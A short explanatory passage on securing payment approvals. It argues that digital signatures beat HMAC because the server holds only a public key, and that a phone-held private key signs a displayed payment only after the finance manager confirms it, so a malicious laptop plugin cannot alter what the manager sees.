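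The key that creates approvals is easier to protect with digital signatures than with HMAC, because the payment service needs only the public key. An attacker who copies everything on that server still can't create an approval. The private key can stay on the finance manager's phone, which receives the payment of 88 dollars to account 04417, displays it and signs it only after the manager agrees. A plugin on the employee's laptop can still send the phone a different payment, but the manager would see the different amount or account on a screen the plugin doesn't control.
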